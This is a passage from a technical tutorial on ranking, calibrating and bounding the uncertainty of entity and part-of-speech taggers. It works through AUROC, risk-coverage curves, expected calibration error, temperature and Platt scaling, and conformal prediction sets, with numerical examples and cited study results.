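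The precision-recall area depends more than AUROC on the most uncertain outputs, which a reviewer sees first, so the two measures can rank uncertainty scores differently. In tests on Arabic text classification in *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), the top probability and the variance across dropout passes both had an AUROC of 0.64, but their precision-recall areas were 0.30 and 0.36. The standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.07, so this gap may be due to chance.

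### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of outputs that an operator accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, risk is 10% at full coverage and 5% at 80% coverage, which gives two points on the risk-coverage curve. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of testing back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, which assigned one penalty to accepted errors and another to rejections.

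The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A random order keeps the risk at 10% throughout and has an area of 0.10. A perfect order accepts all 900 right entities first, so the risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 90%. For an error rate r, the perfect area is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

which is 0.005 when r is 0.10.

The area under the risk-coverage curve gives heavy weight to confident errors. An error on the most confident of 1,000 outputs raises the risk at every level of coverage and adds 0.0075 to the area, while an error halfway down the list adds 0.0007. This weighting suits an operator who wants very few errors among the accepted outputs, but it also makes the area sensitive to a few annotation mistakes among the confident outputs.

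The area under the curve also depends on the range of coverage included. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which tries to reproduce a published result about language models, notes that the original study did not state this range. When 63% of 300 answers are right, a perfect ranking has an area of about 0.08 over the full curve but about 0.01 if the curve stops at 73.7% coverage.

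The area depends heavily on the error rate, so some researchers subtract the area of a perfect ranking to get the excess area. *GroundControl* (2026), which tests navigation agents, reports the excess because the raw area varies with task difficulty. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* uses it because a method can get a better AUROC just by being more accurate. The excess still depends on the error rate, although the second paper describes it as measuring ranking quality alone. A random order has an excess of 0.095 when 10% of outputs are wrong and 0.010 when 1% are wrong, even though the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

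Dividing a score's improvement over random ranking by the gap between random and perfect ranking corrects for this. *SpanUQ* reports that its own score closed 59% of that gap. Rejecting the most uncertain 20% of spans lowered the error rate among the rest from 18.6% to 10.5%.

Estienne and colleagues object that the area does not reflect whether a score is a sensible probability, since any change that preserves the scores' order leaves the area unchanged. They prefer to measure the average penalty from errors and withheld outputs. Suppose each accepted error has a penalty of 1 and each withheld output has a penalty of γ. In the example, flagging 200 entities gives an average penalty of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.2γ per entity, against 0.10 for accepting everything, so flagging reduces the penalty if γ is below 0.3. Their measure uses γ as the cut-off and averages the penalty over a range of γ values,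 so a score can do well only if its size is meaningful.

### How the error rate and the unit change the results

Suppose the tagger improves until only 1% of its entities are wrong, while the flags still mark 60% of the wrong entities and 15.6% of the correct ones.

| | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 |
| Right entities flagged | 140 of 900 | 154 of 990 |
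| Precision of the flags | 30% | 4% |
| Error rate among the rest | 5% | 0.5% |

If the rest of the ranking is also unchanged, the AUROC is the same in both columns. But a reviewer who had to check about three entities per error now has to check about 27. Precision reflects this workload more closely than the AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks errors. The area under the risk-coverage curve falls sharply, even though the ranking is no better.

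Changing the unit can have an even larger effect. For example, a test set might have 1,000 tokens inside predicted entities, of which 100 are wrong, with an AUROC of 0.75 among them. Adding 9,000 ordinary O tokens, all correct and all with lower uncertainty scores than any error, raises the AUROC to (900 × 0.75 + 9,000 × 1) / 9,900 = 0.98, although nothing has changed for a reviewer who checks entities. The precision-recall area stays the same, because the added tokens would be flagged only after all the errors. The risk-coverage area falls, because the error rate drops from 10% to 1%.

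The error rate is higher at the sentence level, so random flags have higher precision there. Results at different levels are therefore not comparable, even for the same tagger and text. Entity-level tests usually include only the entities that the tagger predicted, so a score can get an AUROC of 0.9 even if the tagger misses half the names in a document.

### The 2022 comparison of dropout, ensembles and distance

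The broadest comparison of uncertainty scores for taggers covered here is a 2022 study by Vazhentsev and colleagues, who described it as the first to examine such scores for entity recognition. They trained a tagger based on ELECTRA, a pretrained Transformer, on a tenth of the CoNLL-2003 training data (about 1,400 sentences) and tested it on about 3,500 sentences, or about 46,400 tokens. They repeated each experiment with six random seeds.

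They counted a sentence as wrong if any of its tokens was wrong. For most methods, a sentence's score was the sum of its token scores, but for distance it was the maximum token score. Their version of the risk-coverage area uses the cumulative sum of errors and does not lie between 0 and 1, so the figures below are comparable only within a column. Lower is better, and the second number is the standard deviation over seeds.

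| Score | By token | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one pass | 6.08 ± 0.62 | 18.81 ± 3.35 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.04 ± 1.03 | 15.79 ± 3.34 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.02 ± 1.24 | 13.18 ± 4.60 |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.12 ± 0.71 | 16.78 ± 2.44 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 10.33 ± 3.55 | 17.05 ± 5.07 |
| Distance with spectral normalisation | 7.21 ± 1.34 | 17.29 ± 3.58 |
| SNGP (Gaussian process) | 56.43 ± 23.03 | 44.80 ± 11.00 |

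The ensemble had the lowest area in both columns. Its area was about a third lower than the top probability's by token and 30% lower by sentence. Full dropout lowered the sentence area by 16% and barely changed the token area.

Several of the spreads overlap, especially by sentence. If the runs were independent, dropout's advantage of 3.0 by sentence would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The ensemble's advantage would be about 3.6 standard errors by token and 2.4 by sentence. Comparing dropout with the single-pass score seed by seed could be more precise, since one trained tagger can supply both scores.

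The ensemble's lead may also come partly from making fewer errors. If averaging reduced the number of errors, the area would be lower even if the ranking were no better. The table also favours methods with several variants, because it reports one of the best variants of each, while the top probability had only one. This made little difference for the ensemble, whose other reported score, based on average probability, had areas of 4.16 and 13.93.

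The distance score did badly at the token level, perhaps because tokens labelled O are so varied. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the Gaussian process's much worse result to the fact that it was designed to classify whole texts. They also tried two training penalties meant to make the model's confidence more reliable. Both had improved the top-probability score on two of the three text classification tasks, but they made it worse on entity tagging, raising its sentence-level area from 18.81 to 21.31 and 20.32.

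A repeat with DeBERTa, another pretrained Transformer, supports some of these findings more than others:

| Score | By token | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one pass | 5.32 ± 1.36 | 17.01 ± 4.44 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.91 ± 0.95 | 14.29 ± 3.50 |
| Deep ensemble (average probability) | 3.23 ± 1.56 | 11.77 ± 2.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.83 ± 1.45 | 14.43 ± 4.17 |

The ensemble was again the best of the four, and dropout again lowered the sentence figure by 16%. But distance was now about as good as dropout in both columns, so its poor token result with ELECTRA seems to depend on the network rather than on tagging in general.

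The study trained its taggers on a small amount of news text and tested them on the same kind of text. A tagger trained on all 14,000 sentences would make fewer errors, and the gain from an ensemble might be smaller or larger.

### Why dropout helped with sentences but not tokens

Vazhentsev and colleagues report this difference without explaining it. It may result from how they combined token scores, because a token-level test uses only the order of the scores, while a sum also depends on their size.

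Suppose a ten-token sentence contains one error, and a 40-token sentence is entirely right:

| | Sentence with an error | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.10 + 9 × 0.001 = 0.109 | 40 × 0.003 = 0.120 |
| Dropout | 0.25 + 9 × 0.001 = 0.259 | 40 × 0.003 = 0.120 |

In both rows, the wrong token has the highest score of all 50 tokens, so dropout cannot improve the token ranking. But the single pass ranks the two sentences in the wrong order, because many small scores add up to more than a single moderate score. Dropout raises the wrong token's score enough to correct the sentence order.

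Scoring each sentence by its least certain token would test this explanation. The resulting sentence ranking depends only on the order of the token scores, so if the explanation is right, most of dropout's advantage should disappear. If it does, rescaling the single-pass scores might achieve much of the same gain without 20 extra passes.

The two tests also weight errors differently. A sentence with five wrong tokens counts as five errors in the token test but one in the sentence test, so the sentence test gives more weight to isolated errors, which dropout may be better at finding. A third possible explanation is chance, though the similar result with DeBERTa makes it less likely.

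### Newer tests of entity taggers

Chaganti tested GLiNER's confidence score for each predicted entity, using three sizes of the model with no further training. An entity counted as correct only if both its boundary and its type matched the reference. The table shows AUROC with 95% confidence intervals, calculated by resampling documents. In the first two datasets, each document is a single sentence.

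| Model | CoNLL-2003 (news) | WNUT-17 (user posts) | RSS-News (long articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.80 (0.77–0.83) |
| Medium | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) |
| Large | 0.77 (0.72–0.81) | 0.78 (0.73–0.82) | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |

All nine AUROC results are well above 0.5, so the scores rank errors usefully without extra computation, even though they are far too high as probabilities. However, AUROC is a poor way to choose a tagger. The medium model had the highest AUROC on user posts and long articles but the lowest F1 of the three models on both. On user posts, its F1 was 0.45, against 0.60 for the large model. It probably made many extra errors that were easy to spot, which raise AUROC without improving the output.

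The samples were small, with 300 sentences each from the first two datasets and 93 articles from the third. The 93 articles contain 1,760 entities, but three language models drafted their reference labels, which a person then corrected. The reviewer left 98.7% of the suggested entities unchanged, and Chaganti acknowledges that seeing the suggestions may have made the reviewer more likely to accept them. The single-author study tests only GLiNER's own confidence, so it cannot show whether dropout or an ensemble would rank errors better.

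Zheng and colleagues obtained a higher figure with a BERT tagger trained on about 1,000 sentences from financial filings. On another 299 sentences from filings, the tagger's average top probability had an AUROC of 0.92 (standard deviation 0.016 over three seeds). Keeping only the more confident half of its entities raised precision from 66.7% to 98.7%. The AUROC fell to 0.63 on financial news and 0.62 on tweets, so the high figure applies only to text similar to the training data.

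They also tested a small language model that writes its entities as a list. On filings, the AUROCs were:

- 0.84 for the probability of the whole output
- 0.80 for the probability of the entity's own text
- 0.69 for the share of five sampled lists that contained the entity
- 0.49 for the probability of the type label

The whole-output score ranked entity errors best, even though it is the same for every entity in a sentence. This suggests that errors were concentrated in certain sentences. The sampled lists required five extra generations and did worse, perhaps partly because five lists allow only six possible scores, which leads to many ties. The type label's probability ranked errors no better than guessing.

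*ALIEN* found that top probability and entropy did substantially worse on WNUT-17 than the added output layer trained on the tagger's errors. By contrast, GLiNER's unmodified confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85 on Chaganti's sample from the same dataset. The two findings are compatible because the taggers and the units differed, but they suggest that results for top probability from one tagger are a poor guide to another.

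The same study compared 13 scores on 35 combinations of model and text classification dataset. The added layer had the best average rank, 1.2. Plain entropy (3.2) and top probability (3.3) came next, ahead of every distance score and every classifier trained on the network's internal vectors. The comparison did not include dropout or ensembles, but it shows that the simplest scores are a strong baseline.

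The clinical study by Jiwani and colleagues compares top probability, Monte Carlo dropout and their decision tree at one cut-off per method, so it does not test ranking over all cut-offs. It measures F1 or the share of true and false entities that the filter removes. Clinical experts chose the false entities because they resembled real ones, as with "ER" for emergency room, so the task is harder than filtering a tagger's ordinary output.

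These are the results on MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records:

| Entity type | Method | True entities lost | False entities removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | Top probability | 6% | 0% |
| Biomarkers | Dropout | 6% | 2% |
| Biomarkers | Decision tree | 6% | 88% |
| Surgery | Top probability | 1% | 32% |
| Surgery | Dropout | 3% | 68% |
| Surgery | Decision tree | 2% | 55% |

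For biomarkers, the decision tree was clearly better, since it removed the most false entities while all three methods lost the same share of true ones. The top probability did worse than random removal, although the sample contained only about 200 true and 150 false biomarkers. For surgery, dropout removed more false entities than the tree but also lost more true ones. Because each method was tested at only one cut-off, it is unclear which of the two ranks errors better.

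## Calibrating scores into probabilities

An operator who accepts every output above a stated confidence needs calibrated scores as well as a good ranking. Post-hoc calibration fits a correction on labelled text and applies it to the tagger's scores without changing the tagger.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups the outputs into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated tagger's points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the tagger is overconfident and above it where the tagger is underconfident.

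Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a tagger predicts 100 entities:

| Confidence | Entities | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
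| Above 0.9 | 50 | 0.96 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.08. The tagger is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE doesn't show this because it uses only the size of each gap.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging the lower two bins gives 50 entities with an average confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.66. Their gaps have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the ECE falls to 0.04. Very small bins can raise the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated tagger's confidences are all close to 0.8 and each output has its own bin, the gap is about 0.2 for right outputs and 0.8 for wrong ones, so the ECE is about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

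Nguyen and O'Connor call choosing a fair bin size a major unsolved issue. They put an equal number of outputs in each bin because taggers' probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so equal-width bins in the middle would be almost empty. With 200 outputs in a bin, the standard error of the bin's accuracy is at most 0.035.

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a small sample. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, show how to estimate how high it can be by chance for Laya, a model that chooses an answer from a list of options. They keep the model's confidences, mark each answer right or wrong at random with those probabilities, and compute the ECE. They repeat this 300 times. In 95% of the simulations, the ECE was below about 0.05 for a group of 681 answers and below about 0.20 for a group of 25, so an observed ECE below those values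 is not evidence of miscalibration.

ECE also ignores ranking. It would be zero if every entity in the table got a confidence of 0.78, the overall accuracy. The Brier score, however, worsens when the ranking is lost. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the output is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. If each entity starts with its bin's average confidence, changing every confidence to 0.78 raises the Brier score from 0.163 to 0.172. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares calibration methods by how much they improve the Brier score.

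### Easy tokens and mixed groups

O tokens can make a tagger look well calibrated. Suppose a tagger labels 9,200 of 10,000 tokens as O, with an average confidence of 0.995 and an accuracy of 99.5%. It labels the other 800 as parts of entities, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 70%. If the two groups fall into different bins, the ECE is 0.92 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016, which looks excellent even though the confidences on entity tokens are on average 20 points too high.

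Opposite errors in different groups can also partly cancel, which lowers the overall ECE. Laya's average confidence was 22 points too high on questions with twelve options and 5 points too low on questions with three to five. The ECE over all questions was 0.073, but the average of the ECEs for the four question groups was 0.143. Applying one correction to every question raised the overall ECE to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite changes. A separate correction for each group reduced the average of the group ECEs to 0.073. Language models wrote and labelled Khan and Misri's test data, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to taggers. But the same cancellation could happen between entity types, for example if a tagger is overconfident about products and underconfident about people, so the ECE is worth computing separately for each type that has enough examples.

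### Calibrating the unit someone acts on

*Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* (Jagannatha and Yu, 2020) uses the term "event of interest" for the outcome whose probability an operator needs. For an operator who accepts or rejects entities, the event is that the correct labelling contains the predicted entity with the same boundaries and type. The data for fitting the correction should then have one row per predicted entity, with its score and whether it was right.

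Calibrating token scores is not enough to calibrate entity scores, because token errors are not independent. If each token of "New York" has a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time, the entity is right 90% of the time when the two tokens' errors always coincide and 80% when they never do. A correction fitted on all tokens also mainly suits those labelled O (outside any entity), because they are usually the majority.

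Calibration results for one unit, such as single tags, may not hold for another, such as pairs of tags. Nguyen and O'Connor compared a CRF with a hidden Markov model (HMM), an older type of tagger that models how labels generate words. The CRF was better calibrated on 39 of 47 part-of-speech tags, while the HMM was better calibrated on 29 of the 100 most common pairs of consecutive tags. *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model* (2023) also warns that applying the same correction to every token does not calibrate a sequence well.

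Fitting the correction on entities also makes the rule for combining token scores less important, because a calibrator can learn how often entities with a given mean token probability are correct. The rule still affects how entities are ranked, and a simple correction cannot improve that ranking much.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. The earlier logits for "Paris" were 2.0, 1.7, 0 and −1. With T = 2 they become 1.0, 0.85, 0 and −0.5:

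| | B-PER | B-LOC | B-ORG | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| T = 2 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Temperature scaling does not change which label is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the method popular by finding that it was the simplest correction for neural networks and often the most effective.

One can choose T by trying a range of values on held-out labelled text and keeping the one with the lowest average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. For example, suppose a tagger with two labels gives 100 outputs a confidence of 0.95, and 80 of them are right. The gap between the two logits is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, but matching the 80% accuracy requires a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. The best T is therefore 2.94/1.39 = 2.12. The same T lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.90 and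 a confidence of 0.70 to 0.60.

An operator who has only the final probabilities can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale them to add up to one, which gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. However, rounding the probabilities can make the best T hard to determine. Khan and Misri's logs had four decimal places, so many small probabilities appeared as zero. The best T for the twelve-option questions ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on the tiny value they substituted for zero, although the calibration error hardly changed. Storing the logits avoids this problem.

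### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling cannot move a yes-or-no confidence across 0.5. The logit of a confidence c is ln(c/(1 − c)), which is positive whenever c is above 0.5, and dividing by T leaves it positive. If a tagger accepts only spans that score above 0.5, but just 40% of them are right, no temperature can lower their confidence to 0.40. This may be one reason temperature scaling only partly corrected GLiNER's confidence, which had an ECE of 0.24 to 0.47 in Chaganti's tests.

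Platt scaling adds a shift:

new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and logistic regression fits a and b to outputs marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a = 1/T and b = 0. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.31. The outputs stay in the same order as long as a is positive, and a was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

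Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. Sort the outputs by confidence, and wherever a lower-confidence group has a higher accuracy than the next group, merge the two. Suppose five outputs have these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| New confidence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

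The outputs at 0.70 and 0.80 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both an accuracy of 0.5. It can fit any rising curve, but with little data it produces unjustified certainties, such as the 0 and the 1s here. It also creates ties, which lose part of the ranking. Histogram binning is a related method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin.

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Methods that fit smooth curves generally beat those that output steps, including plain isotonic regression. For yes-or-no predictions, Platt scaling on the logit was one of the three best methods on average. Some software applies Platt scaling to the probability instead, which made predictions worse than no correction on one large group of datasets. The experiments used tables and images, not text, but the methods take only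 probabilities as input, so the results are a reasonable guide for taggers.

### How much labelled text calibration needs

Khan and Misri varied the number of labelled answers available for each question group. The table shows how many labelled answers each method needed to cut the average calibration error on other answers by at least 35%.

| Method | What it fits | Labelled answers per group |
|---|---|---|
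| Temperature scaling | One number | 10 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | 20 |
| Histogram binning | Up to eight bin accuracies | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | As many steps as the data produce | 80 |

Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 answers per group, and at 320 its average error was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. Isotonic regression had an error of zero on the answers used to fit it but 0.108 on held-out answers, so calibration error on the fitting data is a poor guide to error on new answers.

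These counts are probably too low for an accurate tagger, because a calibrator learns from errors as well as correct outputs. About 30% of Laya's answers were wrong, so 20 answers contained about six errors. If only 5% of a tagger's entities are wrong, finding six errors takes about 120 entities. Even more are needed if errors cluster within documents. Extra data can keep improving even temperature scaling. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), temperature scaling gave an image classifier an ECE of 0.024 with 250 labelled images and 0.011 with 5,000.

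Checking the correction takes more labels than fitting it. A temperature fitted on 20 entities may be good, but Khan and Misri's simulations suggest that a test on a few dozen entities could not distinguish good calibration from an error of 10 points. An operator with 500 labelled entities could split the documents into five parts, fit the correction on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set once. This uses all 500 entities for testing, each with a correction that was fitted without it.

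### Part-of-speech taggers in 2015

Nguyen and O'Connor's 2015 study predates current neural taggers, but it shows that equally accurate models can differ in calibration. They trained an HMM and a CRF to label *Wall Street Journal* articles, giving the CRF fewer training sentences so that both models had an accuracy of about 88.7%. The HMM was very underconfident, while the CRF was overconfident but better calibrated overall.

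They tested every possible tag on each of 33,306 tokens, which gives about 1.6 million yes-or-no predictions. The correct answer is "no" for 46 of the 47 tags on each token, and many of these are easy to predict. Like O tokens, these easy cases can make a pooled result look better, so the separate results for each tag are more informative.

### Training a second model on dropout outputs

Jagannatha and Yu trained a second model to predict whether each output of a tagger was right. For entities, their method works as follows:

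1. Run the tagger ten times with dropout on and average the logits.
2. Find the two or three best labellings and list the entities in each.
3. For each entity, record its average probability over the passes, the spread of that probability, the rank of its labelling and its length.
4. Mark each entity right or wrong on labelled text held out from the tagger's training.
5. Train boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict which entities are right.

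They applied a similar method to part-of-speech tagging, where the event of interest was that every tag in the sentence was right. These are the ECEs for taggers built on BERT models:

| Method | Part-of-speech tags, whole sentences | CoNLL-2003 entities | Entities in health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 35.1% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Platt scaling | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Boosted trees, average probability only | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
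| Full method | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The full method made a large difference for whole sentences. For CoNLL-2003 entities, it beat Platt scaling by 0.09 points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

Length probably explains much of the difference. A sentence's raw probability combines many token probabilities, so small errors compound. Suppose a tagger gives every token a probability of 0.99, but only 98% are right, and the errors are independent. For a 25-token sentence, the predicted probability is then 0.78 and the actual probability is 0.60, a gap of about 17 points. For a two-token entity, they are 0.98 and 0.96, a gap of only 2 points. Calibration had little to correct on CoNLL-2003, which fits the observation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) that BERT-type models tend to be moderately well calibrated without it.

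In the sentence results, the 35.1% is for the raw sentence probability, while the 15.9% is for Platt scaling applied to a dropout average adjusted for sentence length, so the drop reflects the change of input as well as the scaling. Boosted trees given the same average reached 2.6%. Most of the remaining improvement therefore came from replacing Platt's S-shaped curve with a more flexible one, and adding the spread, rank and additional labellings contributed less than a percentage point.

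Berta and colleagues found that general-purpose boosted trees usually did worse than methods designed for calibration. Boosted trees produce step functions, and the experiments also showed that step-like corrections can do well on ECE while making the Brier score worse.

The rank was essential once the training data included lower-ranked labellings. With the three best labellings but no rank, the ECE on CoNLL-2003 entities was about 17%, and adding the rank reduced it to 2.0%. Adjusting for length brings the probabilities of alternative labellings closer together. If the best labelling of a 20-token sentence is 1.5 times as probable as the next, their length-adjusted probabilities differ by only 2%, although the second is much more likely to be wrong.

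The second model can also change which entity the tagger outputs. In a cricket report, the tagger gave "off-spinner Such" a probability of 90.1% and the correct name, "Such", 89.0%. But the longer name's probability varied more across the dropout passes, and the second model gave "Such" 86.6% and the longer name 86.3%. Across all of CoNLL-2003, choosing entities this way raised F1 only from 89.5 to 89.8.

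### Correcting for the way a tagger was trained

Sometimes the cause of miscalibration is known, and part of the correction needs no labels. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes CALON, a span-based model released in October 2026. For each stretch of text, CALON divides the probability among the requested entity types and a null class, meaning "not an entity". Nearly all stretches belong to the null class, so the training loss gives those stretches a tenth of the normal weight. This makes the model's odds for the null class about ten times too low.

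The correction adds ln 10 = 2.30 to the null logit, a shift like the b in Platt scaling. Suppose CALON assigns "Ajax" a probability of 0.80 for organisation and 0.20 for null. The odds of null are 0.25, and multiplying them by ten gives 2.5. The corrected probability of organisation is 1/(1 + 2.5) = 0.29. Temperature scaling could not make null more probable than organisation here, because it never reverses the order of two classes.

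Wang and colleagues tested CALON on 15 entity datasets without using labelled examples from them for training or calibration. The original version, which already had a fitted temperature, had an average ECE of 0.33. Adding the null-class correction and choosing a new threshold for accepting entities reduced this to 0.27, and refitting the temperature reduced it further to 0.23. They chose the new threshold and temperature using labelled text from the training sources. Average F1 fell only from 61.5 to 61.2.

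An average gap of 23 points is still far too large for the confidences to be used as probabilities. But the correction is worth making in any tagger trained with a fixed lower weight on O tokens or null spans, since it only requires knowing that weight.

CALON's ECE covers only the predictions it returned, so it does not measure calibration on missed entities. A score over every candidate, however, can hide improvement in the returned predictions. For relations between entities, the correction and new temperature cut the ECE of returned predictions from 0.25 to about 0.1, but the Brier score over all candidate pairs stayed at about 0.16 because most pairs had no relation. An operator who needs the probability that a name was missed should fit and test a separate correction on tokens marked O or on rejected spans, using small bins among the least certain ones so that easy cases do not dominate.

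## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outputs that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%, whereas calibration attaches a trustworthy probability to a single output. The chosen rate is usually called coverage, which here does not mean the share of outputs an operator accepts. Conformal prediction works with any trained tagger, even one with inaccurate probabilities.

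### Building a set

1. Choose an error rate α and a nonconformity score, which is higher for labellings that the tagger finds less plausible. A simple choice is one minus the labelling's probability.
2. Take n labelled sentences that played no part in training, and compute the score of each one's correct labelling.
3. Take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
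4. For a new sentence, keep every candidate labelling that scores at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. If that score is 0.80, the set contains every labelling with a probability of at least 0.20. For "Ajax Amsterdam won", the four most probable labellings had probabilities of 0.375, 0.250, 0.125 and 0.125. The set includes the first two, which mark "Ajax Amsterdam" and "Ajax" respectively as the club's name. A threshold of 0.90 would also include the other two.

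To prove the guarantee, we rank the score of the new sentence's correct labelling together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new sentence was drawn in the same way as the calibration sentences, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct labelling.

If the calibration sample is too small, the prediction set has to include every possible labelling. For example, with 15 sentences and α = 0.05, the score required in step 3 is the 16th smallest of 15, which doesn't exist. Avoiding this problem takes at least 19 calibration sentences for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

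### What the guarantee promises

The argument assumes that the calibration sentences and the new sentence are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Sentences drawn at random from one collection meet this condition. It fails when a threshold set on news articles is applied to hospital notes. It also fails when the 99 calibration sentences come from five articles and the new sentence comes from a sixth. Drawing one sentence at random from each of 99 articles would fix the second problem.

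The coverage guarantee is an average over sentences. Coverage of 100% on easy sentences and 80% on hard ones meets a 90% target if the two kinds are equally common. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples, so the coverage of a single threshold can be above or below the target. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration sentences and about 1 point with 999. An operator who keeps one threshold for months should therefore calibrate on more than the minimum number of sentences.

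The simplest use in tagging is to predict a set of labels for each word. *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021) reports coverage of 99.89%, 99.03% and 95.02% for targets of 99.9%, 99% and 95%. The tagger's probability was mostly concentrated on one or two parts of speech.

### Sets of whole labellings

Whole sentences are harder, because they have so many possible labellings. Singer and colleagues consider only the 100 that a CRF ranks highest. Most of their tests use a multilingual tagger on WikiNEuRal, a collection of Wikipedia text in nine languages with automatically generated entity labels. They compare three nonconformity scores, here with a 95% target:

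| Nonconformity score | Coverage | Average labellings per set |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the labelling's probability | 96.8% | 1.8 |
| Total probability of all labellings down to this one | 99.5% | 45.5 |
| The labelling's rank | 94.4% | 1.3 |

The second score produces huge sets because the top few labellings often hold nearly all the probability but fall just short of the threshold. The method then adds dozens of very improbable labellings to make up the difference. One remedy is to build a second set from the labellings' ranks and keep only the labellings in both sets. If each set has at least 97.5% coverage, the overlap has at least 95%. With error rates tuned for an overall target of 95%, this cut the average set size from 45.5 labellings to 2.8.

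The sets in the table are larger than the four steps require because Singer and colleagues randomly decide whether to add the first labelling beyond the threshold. With the first score and a 90% target, their rule gave 92.7% coverage and an average of 1.29 labellings per set. Always leaving that labelling out gave 89.8% coverage and an average of 0.93, which is below one because some sets were empty. A 90% target is of little use here, since the tagger's best labelling was right for 93.5% of sentences.

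The paper's formula for the threshold has "largest" where it needs "smallest". With 99 calibration sentences, the 90th largest score is the 10th smallest, and using it as the threshold would give coverage of about 10%.

### Separate thresholds for length and language

A single threshold covered short sentences too often and long ones too rarely. Sorting the calibration sentences into groups and computing a threshold for each group extends the guarantee to every group. These are the results by sentence length, again for a 95% target:

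| Words | Coverage, one threshold | Average size | Coverage, separate thresholds | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 98.4% | 1.8 | 96.5% | 1.3 |
| 11–20 | 97.8% | 1.8 | 96.7% | 1.6 |
| 21–30 | 96.6% | 1.8 | 96.6% | 1.8 |
| 31–40 | 95.2% | 1.8 | 96.2% | 2.3 |
| Over 40 | 93.3% | 1.8 | 95.8% | 6.1 |

Language had a similar effect. Using a separate threshold for each language raised coverage for Russian from 92.3% to 96.1%, but the average set grew from 1.9 labellings to 6.7. Spanish had been over-covered at 99.2%, and its average set shrank from 1.8 labellings to 1.2.

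A guarantee for each group requires more labelled text. Nine languages and five length groups make 45 combinations, and 200 sentences for each would come to 9,000. The guarantee applies to each group as a whole, so coverage may still fall short for 19-word sentences within the group of 11 to 20 words.

### Sets for single entities

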